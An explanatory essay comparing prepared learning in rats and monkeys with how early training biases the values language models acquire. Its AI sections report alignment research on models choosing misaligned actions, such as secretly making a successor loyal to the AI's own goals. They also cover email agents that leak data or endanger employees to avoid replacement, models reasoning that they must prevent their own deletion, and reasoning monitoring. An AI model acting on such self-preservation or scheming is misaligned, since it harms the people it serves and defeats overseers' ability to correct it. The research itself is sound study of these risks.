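# Prepared learning in animals as a model for shaping which values an AI acquires easily

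## Learning biases in animals and the stages of training an AI model

Prepared learning, a term from the study of animals, is learning that needs unusually little experience because the learner is already disposed to it. A rat that falls ill just once after tasting something new may then avoid that taste, but it needs long practice to learn other things and hardly learns some at all. Psychologists attribute much of this unevenness to natural selection on the animal's ancestors. Researchers who train AI models have found a seemingly similar pattern, in which the text a model reads early in training can affect which values it acquires and how well those values survive later training.

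### Conditioning and equipotentiality

Classical conditioning is learning a link between two events when one regularly comes before the other. Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs is the usual example. A dog salivates at food without any training. If a tone sounds shortly before each meal, the dog comes to salivate at the tone as well. The tone is the cue, the food is the outcome, and salivating at the tone is the learned response. If the experimenter keeps sounding the tone but stops serving the food, the response fades, which psychologists call extinction.

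In this account, a light or a smell should work as well as a tone, and the outcome could just as easily be a shock. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, attribute to both Pavlov and the American psychologist Edward Thorndike the premise that a learner should link any cue to any outcome with about equal ease, provided the cues are equally noticeable and intense. This premise is called equipotentiality. The learning researcher Gregory Kimble stated it confidently in 1956, in a passage quoted in a Macmillan textbook, writing that "responses can be conditioned to any stimulus that the organism can perceive". The premise was convenient because, as Domjan (2015) explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, if the laws of learning are universal, psychologists can discover them in any standard set-up, such as rats pressing levers or pigeons pecking keys.

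In 1966 the American psychologist Martin Seligman ate filet mignon with sauce béarnaise and began to vomit about six hours later. After that, the sauce tasted foul to him. Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, described the episode as conditioning, with the sauce as the cue, the illness as the outcome, and nausea and the foul taste as the learned response. But it differed from ordinary conditioning. The gap between cue and outcome was far longer than those used in laboratories, and only the sauce turned foul, not the steak or the white plates. The aversion had lasted 13 years, whereas ordinary conditioned responses extinguish readily. It also survived Seligman's discovery that stomach flu was going around and that the sauce probably hadn't made him ill. The selectivity made evolutionary sense, since food is more likely than plates to cause sickness. A single anecdote is weak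 evidence, but within weeks John Garcia published experiments in which rats linked taste with illness in a similarly selective way.

### Seligman's continuum

In a 1970 paper, *On the Generality of the Laws of Learning*, Seligman replaced equipotentiality with a continuum. Prepared associations are at one end, and an animal can learn them in as little as one trial. Unprepared associations fill the broad middle and take repeated pairings. Contraprepared associations are at the other end, and an animal learns them only after extensive experience, or never. Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness* describes the measure as how much training the organism needs. Slightly more exactly, it is how much input a learner must receive before the response appears reliably. Each position on the continuum describes a combination of species, cue and outcome, so it makes no sense to call a taste "prepared"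 without naming what the taste predicts.

This measure describes how easy a lesson is without explaining why. It is circular to say that rats learn a link quickly because it is prepared if the only evidence that it is prepared is that rats learn it quickly. Burgos (2015) notes in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, that some researchers object to the phrase "biological constraints" partly because it explains nothing. Seligman was fairly open about this gap, writing that different physiological and cognitive mechanisms "may underlie the dimension".

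When animals seem to learn one association faster than another, the difference may not lie in learning. Overmier and Meyers-Manor (2015), in *Alerts for Assessing "Biological Constraints" on Learning*, describe a 1981 study in which Linwick, Paterson and Overmier paired a tone and a light separately with a footshock. A simple comparison of the final fear responses would have suggested that the animals had learned more about one cue than the other. But the experimenters also measured the effect of each cue when it carried no information about the shock, using a behaviour that could decrease as well as increase. One cue inhibited the behaviour before any learning took place. Once they allowed for the different starting points, the amount of learning was equal. Overmier and Meyers-Manor accept that real biological constraints exist, but argue that many experiments cannot distinguish them from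 a shift in attention or an uneven baseline.

According to Ohman and Mineka, specialists in animal learning almost immediately criticised Seligman's claim that prepared associations obey different laws of learning, and have not taken it seriously since the 1970s. The part of his theory that lasted is selective association, in which a link forms easily between a cue and one kind of outcome but not between the same cue and another kind.

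### The training stages of a language model

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers change in stages during training. Few developers publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the finished ones (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), so Olmo 3 is a good example.

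Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model reads text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the actual next token, so the error is close to zero when p is close to 1. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Olmo 3's larger model was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from scientific papers and other sources. A typical passage might be a film summary containing the line "the ship's computer refused to open the door". The result is a base model, which, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, continues a text instead of answering it. Given the question "How do I boil an egg?", it may well continue with "How do I poach an egg?", as if the question were part of a list.

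Midtraining continues the same exercise as pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, and emphasized mathematics, code and answering questions. One example might be a word problem about train times followed by a worked solution. Ettinger and colleagues also included some instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. Pretraining, midtraining and a short further stage on long documents took about 47 of the 56 days that the team spent on the larger model, and post-training took the other nine.

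Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a request with a good response, and the model learns to predict the response. For instance, a request for help getting into a neighbour's email account might be paired with a polite refusal. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch to study the effects of early text. They used 2.15 million conversations for supervised fine-tuning, about 150,000 of which concerned safety.

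Preference optimisation comes next. Each training example consists of a request and two answers, one preferred and one rejected. For instance, the preferred answer might plainly correct a user's mistaken belief about vaccines, while the rejected one flatters the user and agrees. The older method trains a reward model on such comparisons to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. It calculates how far the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen above its level in a frozen copy of the starting model, does the same for the rejected answer, and adjusts the weights to widen the difference between the two. Tice and colleagues used 270,000 such pairs of answers.

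In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives scores for them. When a task has a checkable result, a simple program can do the scoring instead of a reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this method for school mathematics problems and for instructions that a program can check were followed. The training text is then only the problem ("A shop sells pens in boxes of 12...") and the correct number. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model produce several answers to one problem and compares each score with the group's average. *WildTrace* (2026) used groups of eight. If three of the eight answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 3/8. The correct answers are 5/8 above the average and become more probable, while the wrong ones are 3/8 below it and become less probable. If all eight are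 wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so what it can learn depends a good deal on its existing habits.

### What it means for a model to have a value

A value, in a model, is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes over others, including in situations the model was not trained on. A model can have values in this sense whether or not it has feelings or beliefs. Memorised answers do not count as values, because a model trained on a thousand stories about an AI accepting shutdown may choose "accept" when a question describes the same scene, but still resist shutdown in a scene that none of the stories covered.

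Tice and colleagues built their test around this distinction. With another model's help, they wrote 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned action (in line with what the AI's developers and users intend) and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers also generated training documents about AIs in similar scenarios, thousands per question, but they generated none for the remaining 1,503. Memorised answers should help only with the questions covered by documents, while a value should also carry over to the rest.

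A base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 45% of the covered questions and 40% of the uncovered ones. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut these rates to 9% and 6%, so what the model learned extended beyond the situations in the documents. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate on covered questions to 51% but left the rate on uncovered ones at 40%. By the definition above, the good examples produced something like a value, while the bad ones modestly changed the answers to covered questions.

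It is debatable how unfamiliar the uncovered questions were, because they also came from writing about AI safety and had the same two-option form. The researchers varied the wording and swapped the order of the options, so a preference for answer "A" cannot account for the results. But a model that chooses an option may not act on it, and Tice and colleagues describe the test as measuring how the model predicts an AI assistant would behave. They call the underlying tendency the alignment prior, meaning the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a pretrained model produces when a prompt asks it to act as an AI assistant.

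### From trials to training examples

Evolution shapes how an animal learns during its lifetime, much as design and early training shape how a model learns in later training. In both cases, the earlier process leaves behind a learning bias, meaning anything that makes a learner favour some conclusions over others that fit its data equally well. The analogy is loose, and people dispute it, not least because pretraining, unlike evolution, is itself learning from examples. Where early training ends also depends on the experiment. Midtraining counts as early training in a study of fine-tuning, but as later training in a study of midtraining itself.

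AI research has made an assumption similar to equipotentiality. Tice and colleagues argue that the field's concentration on post-training assumes a "relatively neutral substrate", a capable model that has no particular leanings and can be shaped in any direction by later training. If that were true, every value would take about the same amount of post-training to instill, regardless of what was in the model's pretraining data.

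Researchers can apply Seligman's measure to AI models by counting training examples. For a model M and a value v, N(M, v) is the smallest number of examples needed for the model to choose in line with v on a set share of unfamiliar questions, say 90%. A value with a small N is prepared for that model, and one with an enormous N is contraprepared. The most useful comparison varies only the early training and keeps the value and the later training fixed, because any difference in N must then come from the early training.

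Training examples are harder to count than an animal's trials because an example can be a sentence or a long document, and developers often train on the same examples twice. Researchers therefore report tokens as well. Different baselines also complicate the comparison. On the uncovered questions, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the aligned action 94% of the time before any post-training, against 60% for the ordinary model, so it would pass a 90% mark with N = 0. This head start is a real effect of early training, but it alone is not evidence that the model learns faster from each new example.

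We also can't tell from a small N what kind of lesson the model has learned. A lesson can be easy to acquire, broad in application or hard to lose, and discussions of preparedness often conflate these properties. *Phobias and Preparedness* (Seligman, 2016, reprinted from a 1971 article) lists both one-trial learning and resistance to extinction as marks of a phobia. Ohman and Mineka point out that experimenters may measure a selective association by the speed of learning, the size of the response or its persistence, and that none of these measures is inherently more valid. In a 1975 experiment by Ohman and colleagues, people saw pictures paired with either one or five electric shocks. A single shock was enough to make the response to pictures of snakes or spiders resist extinction, but five were not enough for neutral pictures. The experiment mixed ease of learning with persistence, because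 it varied the amount of input but measured how well the response lasted.

Seligman's aversion to the sauce formed easily and lasted, but it did not extend to the steak on the same plate. A value must apply broadly to count as one, so a developer who measures only how quickly a model learns the trained answers may be measuring something else. A tendency acquired early in training can also fail to persist. Of the models Tice and colleagues trained, the one given extra stories of misbehaving AIs was the most misaligned before post-training. After all the models went through the same fine-tuning and preference optimisation, it chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

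## Taste aversion and training data that fit several values

An animal that falls ill after a meal could learn to avoid the food's taste, smell or colour, or the place where it ate. Rats mostly learn to avoid the taste. John Garcia and his colleagues showed this in the 1960s, and it became the standard example of prepared learning. In 2026, researchers ran a loosely similar experiment on language models, using training examples that fitted more than one value.

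### The bright-noisy water experiment

Garcia came to the subject through radiation research. According to Domjan, low doses seemed to have almost no effect on rats except that they drank less. They drank less only in the radiation chamber, where the water came from plastic bottles, and not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. Garcia's team suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste. When they added the sweetener saccharin to the water in the chamber, the rats drank much less of it.

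In 1966 Garcia and Koelling tested whether illness would turn rats against any cue or only against some. Thirsty rats licked a spout, and each lick delivered sweetened water and set off a light and a noise, which gave the experiment its nickname, "bright-noisy water". After the rats drank, the experimenters shocked the feet of some and made others ill with X-rays or an injection of lithium chloride. Several trials later, they tested the cues separately by measuring how much the rats drank of sweet water without the light and noise, and of plain water with them.

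| What had followed drinking | Sweet water | Plain water with light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | Little or no aversion | Strong aversion |
| Illness | Strong aversion | Little or no aversion |

The reversal between the two rows makes the experiment persuasive. If rats simply noticed tastes more than lights, they would have avoided the sweet water more in both groups. If illness were simply a worse punishment than shock, the ill rats would have avoided both cues more. Domjan knows of no earlier study of a biological constraint with such a convincing reversal. The rats linked shock with the light and noise and not with the taste, which is as much a finding of the experiment as the link between taste and illness that people usually cite.

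Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia recalled in an award address, *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* (1981), that some reviewers thought it had too many treatments and others too few. His team repeated the experiment with hungry rats and food pellets that differed in size or taste. Rats that received shocks learned to avoid pellets by size, and rats that became ill learned to avoid them by taste.

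### The missing control groups

Neither experiment included rats that drank or ate without any shock or illness afterwards, so nobody could say how untrained rats would have behaved. A rat that has just had a shock may avoid any light or noise, and a queasy rat may refuse any strange taste, even if neither has linked the cue with the shock or illness. This effect, called sensitization, could in principle produce the same pattern of results.

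In 1972 Domjan and a colleague added a baseline group of rats that received harmless injections of salt water. Because these rats were neither ill nor shocked, they could not show what illness or shock does on its own. In 1981 Miller and Domjan tested sensitization directly and found that the suspicion was partly right. Shock made rats avoid an unfamiliar light or noise but not an unfamiliar taste, while lithium did the reverse. But the effect of shock wore off within five minutes, and the effect of lithium wore off between 35 minutes and six hours.

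Miller and Domjan then ran an experiment whose results such short-lived effects could not explain. Each rat had just one training trial, in which licking a spout produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then received either lithium or a shock. The next day each rat received the other treatment, so that all had experienced both. On the sixth day the rats could choose between a spout that produced their cue and one that gave plain water. They almost completely avoided the light if a shock had followed it, and the saccharin if illness had followed it. Rats that had seen the light before illness, or tasted saccharin before a shock, showed no sign of learning.

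Garcia was impatient with these arguments and told his audience that he was "sick of pseudoconditioning", a related term for responses that don't depend on a learned link. But he also rightly pointed out that sensitization was itself selective. Illness made rats wary of new tastes in particular, so sensitization showed the same bias as the conditioning experiments.

Adult rats could also have acquired the bias from experience, since they have eaten many meals and feelings in the gut tend to follow tastes rather than flashes of light. So Domjan and his colleagues tested rat pups. Five-day-old pups have closed eyes and ears, so the experimenters replaced the light and noise with a smooth cardboard floor. They ran saccharin solution into the pups' mouths to provide the taste. Illness turned the pups against the taste but not the cardboard, and shock turned them against the cardboard but not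 the taste. One-day-old pups gave similar results. Experience in the womb could still explain the bias, though Domjan finds a genetic explanation more plausible.

Selective association now has good support, but surprisingly few studies have tested it. Domjan counts about three thousand reports on taste aversion and fewer than a dozen that compare both kinds of cue with both kinds of outcome, five of them from his own laboratory.

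### Learning from one meal, hours later

In most laboratory tasks, an animal learns nothing if the outcome comes more than a few seconds after the cue. But a taste aversion can form after a single pairing, even if the illness comes hours after the taste. Garcia found that delays of up to 30 minutes between sweet water and illness had little effect on the strength of the aversion, and rats he first tested a month after the illness showed no apparent loss of it. People form such aversions too, including to food they ate before chemotherapy.

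Taste aversion weakens as the delay between tasting and poisoning grows. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, gave rats a new protein solution and poisoned them half an hour, 4 hours or 24 hours later. The half-hour group formed the strongest aversion, and the 4-hour group formed a weaker one that was still clear compared with the 24-hour group. With sugar water, they had found no significant aversion when the poison came after six hours.

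One explanation for learning over long delays is that the taste lingers in the mouth or stomach, so the real delay is short. But Kalat and Rozin cite several studies showing that rats can learn without any such aftertaste. Revusky suggested that an animal links an outcome to the most recent cue that it can easily associate with that outcome. A rat sees and hears many things in four hours but may taste nothing new, so when the illness starts, the last taste is still the most recent cue that it easily associates with illness. On this account, selective association explains learning over long delays without any special mechanism.

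Kalat and Rozin thought Revusky was partly right. But the aversion weakens with delay even when the rat tastes nothing in the meantime, which his theory doesn't predict. Domjan's results with one-day-old pups are also a problem for the theory. The pups already linked taste with illness selectively, but they formed an aversion only if the lithium came immediately, not 30 minutes later. Selectivity alone is therefore not enough to produce learning over long delays.

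Kalat and Rozin proposed instead that a rat treats any new food as possibly dangerous and gradually learns that it is safe as the hours pass without illness. To test this against the simpler idea that the rat's memory of the taste fades, they gave some rats the protein solution twice, 4 hours and half an hour before the poison. If fading memory were the explanation, the second drink would refresh the memory, and these rats should form at least as strong an aversion as rats that drank only half an hour before. If the rats were learning that the solution was safe, they should form a weaker aversion, because they had gone hours without illness since the first drink.

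The aversion was significantly weaker in all four versions of the experiment. In one version, rats that had drunk the solution twice before the poison later drank a median of 7.5 ml of it, close to the 5.75 ml for rats that had drunk it only once, 4 hours before the poison. The 24-hour group drank 17 ml. In a separate experiment, a single harmless drink three weeks earlier weakened a later aversion, so the rats had evidently not forgotten the taste within six hours. A little harmless experience with a particular taste makes a rat less likely to associate it with illness, so the bias towards associating illness with tastes is not completely fixed.

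### One learning mechanism or several

Kalat and Rozin regarded these features as an evolutionary specialization of learning, adapted to choosing food. Others have defended a single set of general laws whose effects can vary with the situation. Domjan argued in 1983 that apparent biological constraints had strengthened the general theory because researchers had to consider the whole learning situation, including what motivates the animal, to explain them. He still treats learning over delays of hours as an exception, since nobody has found it in other situations.

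In *Hedonics and the "Selective Associations" Biological Constraint on Learning*, Weiss and Panlilio (2015) use experiments with tones and lights to argue for general laws of learning. In a 1973 study, some pigeons pressed a treadle to earn grain and others pressed it to avoid a shock, in both cases while a tone and a red light were on together. When the experimenters later presented the tone and light separately, the birds that had worked for grain responded mostly to the light, while those that had avoided shocks responded mostly to the tone. This looked like a built-in link between light and food and between sound and shock.

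But working for food is also pleasant compared with going without it, and having to avoid shocks is unpleasant compared with being safe. Weiss, Panlilio and a colleague separated the two explanations by giving two groups of animals the same shock-avoidance task while the tone and light were on, but different conditions while they were off. The tone came to control the animals' behaviour if the time with the tone and light was the worse part of the session, and the light did if it was the better part. So the selective association depended on whether the signal meant something relatively good or bad, not on the shock itself. The researchers could also overcome the bias by first training the animals on the disadvantaged cue alone.

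This is good evidence against a fixed link between sounds and shocks, but it points to another bias, between sounds and bad conditions, that also needs explaining. It also has little bearing on taste aversion, which Weiss and Panlilio set aside because it forms so quickly and over such long delays.

Garcia described a result that would be hard to explain with general laws of learning. Normally, when a strong cue and a weak cue appear together, the animal learns less about the weak one. But when illness followed a taste and a smell, the taste strengthened learning about the smell. Rats given a smell alone formed no aversion to it if the illness came 30 minutes later. Rats given the smell together with a taste later avoided the smell on its own, even if the illness had come two hours later. A slower version of ordinary learning might explain the long delays, but it isn't obvious how it would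 explain one cue strengthening learning about another instead of weakening it.

The dispute is partly about words. The specialization Kalat and Rozin propose is largely that a process found elsewhere runs more slowly for food and poison. A defender of general laws could call that the same process with a different setting. The experiments don't settle how many mechanisms there are, but they show that a rat's prior bias strongly affects what it learns from a given experience.

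### When the data fit more than one conclusion

Probability theory gives a compact way to describe such a bias. Suppose a rat falls ill after one drink of bright-noisy water, and consider two hypotheses, that the taste predicts illness and that the light does. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the drink:

P(taste | data) / P(light | data) = [P(data | taste) / P(data | light)] × [P(taste) / P(light)]

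The last ratio is the prior odds, or how much more probable the taste hypothesis was than the light hypothesis before the drink. The ratio before it measures how much better the taste hypothesis fits what happened. Taste and light were both present, so the two hypotheses fit equally well and this ratio is 1. If the prior odds were 20 to 1 in favour of taste, they are still 20 to 1 afterwards. The rat learns from the experience that something about the water is dangerous, but whether it attributes the danger to the taste or the light depends on its prior. This description of rats' behaviour can be useful even if they don't calculate anything.

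The formula also implies that a prior matters less once the data favour one side. If each further trial were twice as probable under the light hypothesis as under its rival, five trials would multiply the odds for light by 2⁵ = 32, enough to overturn odds of 20 to 1 against it.

A developer who fine-tunes a language model on examples of good behaviour has a similar problem. In one example, an assistant that refuses to help break into a neighbour's email account might be protecting the neighbour's privacy, obeying the law or avoiding trouble for its developer. The example fits all of these motives, but they would lead to different behaviour in other situations.

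### Two values from the same cheese preferences

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to set the prior deliberately. Some developers write a Model Spec, or constitution, which states how a model should behave and why, and then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow it. Li and colleagues, working with Anthropic, added a stage before this fine-tuning. They trained the model to predict the text of many varied synthetic documents discussing the spec, such as internal memos, research reports and blog posts.

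In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements of cheese preferences, such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". A model could infer from these a general preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or only a taste in cheese. They wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They then trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, and fine-tuned both on the same cheese data.

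The model trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper and more accessible options in areas the fine-tuning never mentioned, including art, transport and fashion. The model trained on documents about American values took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both effects held on average over four training runs. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese data showed the values less strongly, so the fine-tuning also seemed to contribute.

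Garcia couldn't give his rats a different bias, so he varied the outcome and inferred the bias from what they learned. Li and colleagues changed the bias and kept the later experience fixed, which makes it much clearer that the earlier documents caused the difference.

It is less certain whether the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese data, because the documents might simply make a model more pro-American with or without that data. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated how far the combined effect of the documents and the cheese data exceeded the sum of their separate effects. In a hypothetical example, a model gives pro-American answers 30% of the time with neither, 40% with the cheese data alone, 45% with the documents alone and 70% with both. The separate effects of 10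 and 15 points would take the model to 55%, so the combination adds another 15 points.

Six of the twelve comparisons (six models, two values each) showed a clear positive combined effect, one was marginal and the other five showed none. Llama had an extra effect of 16 points for American values but none for affordability. Mistral-Nemo had an extra effect of 20 points for affordability and almost none for American values. In three models, the documents about America produced more pro-American answers without the cheese data than with it. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and ran each condition only once, so their results don't refute the original. But they suggest that the effect in the cheese experiment can happen but may not be dependable.

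### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also applied their method to a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can then try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning conversations were much simpler single exchanges in which the model answered in line with a spec about self-preservation. The spec explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and it borrows Buddhist ideas about accepting impermanence.

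The most important comparison is with fine-tuning alone. The stronger version of this baseline included written reasoning before each answer, in the style of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about their safety rules. Baines and colleagues later ran the same test on the models that Li and colleagues had released. The table shows the share of cases in which each of the two Alibaba models took a harmful action.

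| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, Baines and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Baines and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The documents had a very large effect on Qwen2.5, and the repeat measurement confirms it. On Qwen3, fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and the documents lowered the rate only from 14% to 7%, or to 11% in the repeat.

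Training the models on the documents first also let the researchers leave written reasoning out of the fine-tuning. In both models, the documents followed by fine-tuning without reasoning worked better than fine-tuning with reasoning but no documents. This could be useful because developers monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, and training directly on that reasoning may make the monitoring less reliable.

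According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, models that had not read the documents often justified harmful actions by citing urgency or their own survival. Models that had read them were more likely to write that they accepted being temporary and to note their own bias towards self-preservation.

In the discussion under *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors explained that the cheese experiment started from base models, but the misalignment tests started from models that had already been through post-training. The aim was to see whether the method would help models already in use. In the misalignment tests, the documents therefore came after the models had learned to act as assistants but before the new fine-tuning.

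### How much fine-tuning data the documents save

Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. This comes close to Seligman's measure of preparedness. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples with the documents than without them to reach a similar misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the examples contained no reasoning and about 10 times fewer when they did.

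The saving is smaller than it looks because the comparison leaves out the 41 million tokens of documents that must also be generated and trained on. The method is worthwhile for a developer if good documents are easier to produce than good conversations, or if the same documents can be reused in many later rounds of fine-tuning. The ratios also come from one training run per setting, so the exact figures are uncertain.

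The advantage shrank as the amount of data grew. On Qwen3, fine-tuning with reasoning eventually caught up, and with enough examples both methods brought misalignment close to zero. On this test, then, the documents sped up learning but didn't let the model learn anything it couldn't have learned from fine-tuning alone. Li and colleagues point out that the test can't distinguish between models that score near zero, so a harder test might still show a difference.

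### Rules with and without reasons

Developers disagree about whether a spec should mostly state rules or mostly explain values. Li and colleagues compared three specs built around the same five rules. One stated only the rules. Another added the reasons and values behind each rule. The third split each rule into many detailed subrules and was as long as the spec with reasons, so length alone could not explain a difference between those two. The Qwen models received the same amount of training on each spec.

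Both longer specs led to less misalignment than the bare rules. The researchers also examined how often models twisted their own rules to justify harm. For example, a model might argue that its rules required it to prevent its own deletion because deletion is irreversible. Qwen2.5 reasoned like this in 20% of cases after training on the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

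A rule given without a reason also fits several conclusions. For example, "Avoid irreversible actions" could be meant to protect people from harm or to protect whatever currently exists, including the AI. Stating the reason rules out the second reading, but a subrule does so only if its author thought of that case. This is probably why reasons did better here, although the gap on Qwen3 is too small to mean much.

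### What later training does to the bias

As the formula implies, unambiguous data can override a bias that settles ambiguous data. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the fine-tuning examples with answers that contradicted the spec about self-preservation. With no contradictory examples, a Qwen2.5 model that had read the documents misbehaved in 6% of cases. With 2% contradictory examples, or about 200 in 10,000, it misbehaved in 31%, and with 20% it misbehaved in 67%, the same rate as the starting model. The documents still helped at the 2% level, where a model that had not read them misbehaved in 65% of cases. In a separate test on a larger model, 2% contradictory examples cut the rate of following the documented rules from 90% to 13%.

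The steeper curve seems more trustworthy than the flatter one Li and colleagues reported, which suggested that the documents gave more protection. The flatter curve began at about 50% misalignment with no contradictory examples, but Li and colleagues reported 5% for the same training elsewhere, and Baines and colleagues measured 3% on the released model.

Harmless training can also weaken the effect. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) continued training the released Qwen3 models on ordinary requests unrelated to self-preservation. At the worst point, the model that had only been fine-tuned had lost 88% of its improvement over the starting model, while the model trained on the documents first had lost 39%. The smaller loss resembles the persistence of a taste aversion, but the experiment didn't test extinction, because the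 added training never presented the old situation with a different result. The finding also rests on a single training run.

De la Fuente and Conmy also found that the method had made the released models worse at difficult science questions, apparently because they had trained on answers written by a different model. Mixing in ordinary answers that Qwen3 had written itself restored most of the lost performance and kept misalignment low, so the good behaviour was not just a side effect of the models being weaker.

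Li and colleagues tested only one kind of misalignment and did not try reinforcement learning afterwards. Google DeepMind found that similar documents helped its Gemini 3 Flash model on most tests, but OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports effects that tended to disappear after training in reasoning.

### Where the parallel stops

The rat's bias concerns which of several earlier events it links to its illness. The model in the cheese experiment has no such choice to make, because its training data clearly show which cheese to prefer, and it learns that preference whatever it has read. But the data don't show which broader value the preference is an example of, so they leave open what the model should do about paintings or trade policy.

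Garcia described a closer parallel from taste aversion research, an experiment with hawks. Hawks that became ill after eating a black mouse then refused both black and white mice. If the black mouse had an unusual taste, the hawks later backed away from black mice on sight but still ate white ones. The hawks had to settle whether the bad meal was an example of mice in general or of black mice, which is the same kind of question as whether cream cheese is an example of cheap food or of American food. But they settled it using a taste that was part of the meal itself, not something they had learned earlier.

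The two biases also form under different conditions. A rat links a taste with illness because the illness followed the taste, and it needs no explanation. According to The Decoder, Li and colleagues found that the documents had to attribute the cheese preferences to the value explicitly, for example by stating that the model prefers cream cheese because it is affordable. Mentioning the values and the preferences together was not enough. Garcia's rats were already disposed to connect certain kinds of events, whereas the models had read an explanation of the specific examples they were about to see.

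## Fear learning and the values models inherit from pretraining

Garcia could not easily rule out that his rats had learned their bias from experience. In the 1980s, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka controlled experience much better by studying fear of snakes in rhesus monkeys that had spent their whole lives in a laboratory and had never seen a snake. The closest equivalent to this starting point in a language model is what pretraining leaves behind, and in some models its effects are still visible after a good deal of later training on human preferences.

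### Monkeys that learned fear from films

Rhesus monkeys that grew up in the wild intensely fear snakes, while those raised in laboratories mostly don't. Mineka and her colleagues suspected that wild monkeys pick up the fear from one another, so they let laboratory monkeys watch wild-reared ones react to snakes. According to *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, five of the six observers in a 1984 experiment readily acquired the fear. Ohman and Mineka add that learning levelled off after eight minutes of watching and the fear had not weakened three months later.

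Perhaps the monkeys would have learned to fear anything that frightened another monkey. This was difficult to test, because an observer's fear depends closely on how frightened the other monkey looks, and monkeys don't normally panic at flowers. So Cook and Mineka filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then edited the film to replace the snake with either a different toy snake or brightly coloured artificial flowers. Both versions showed the same terrified reactions to what looked like different objects.

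In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) showed these films to 22 laboratory-reared monkeys. One group watched only the snake version and the other only the flower version, in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Each session had two films of about eight minutes each. Each film had six one-minute scenes of a monkey showing fear and 14 short scenes of the same monkey calmly reaching over a wooden block for food. Before and after the sessions, they put toy snakes or flowers in an open box between the observer monkey and a treat. They timed how long the observer took to reach across, up to 60 seconds, and noted signs of distress such as grimacing or clutching the cage.

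Before the films, both groups reached for the treat quickly and showed little distress. Afterwards, the snake group took significantly longer to reach over a toy snake and were more distressed by it. The flower group treated flowers much as before.

A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Each film contained both toys, and the filmed monkey appeared terrified of one and calm with the other. Observers that saw fear of the crocodile learned to fear it, while those that saw fear of the rabbit came to fear neither toy and were slightly less distressed by the rabbit than at the start. This design deals with sensitization, the problem that complicated Garcia's results. Both groups saw the crocodile and the same frightened monkey, so if seeing that monkey had simply made observers more afraid of reptiles, both groups should have feared the crocodile.

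In a related experiment, Cook and Mineka used the filmed flowers and toy snakes as signals for food, and monkeys learned about both at a fairly similar rate. This shows that monkeys can learn about flowers, and that their difficulty was specific to fear. The result is less neat than the reversal in Garcia's experiment, since flowers were no better than snakes as a signal for food.

### A readiness to learn

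The monkeys showed no fear the first time they saw a toy snake, so the fear was not inborn. They acquired it only after seeing another monkey's fear. They could also learn not to fear snakes. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes an experiment in which Mineka and Cook first let monkeys watch a calm monkey with snakes. When these observers later watched a frightened monkey, they acquired less fear than usual or none. Similarly, Kalat and Rozin's rats formed a weaker aversion to a taste if they had already drunk it without harm.

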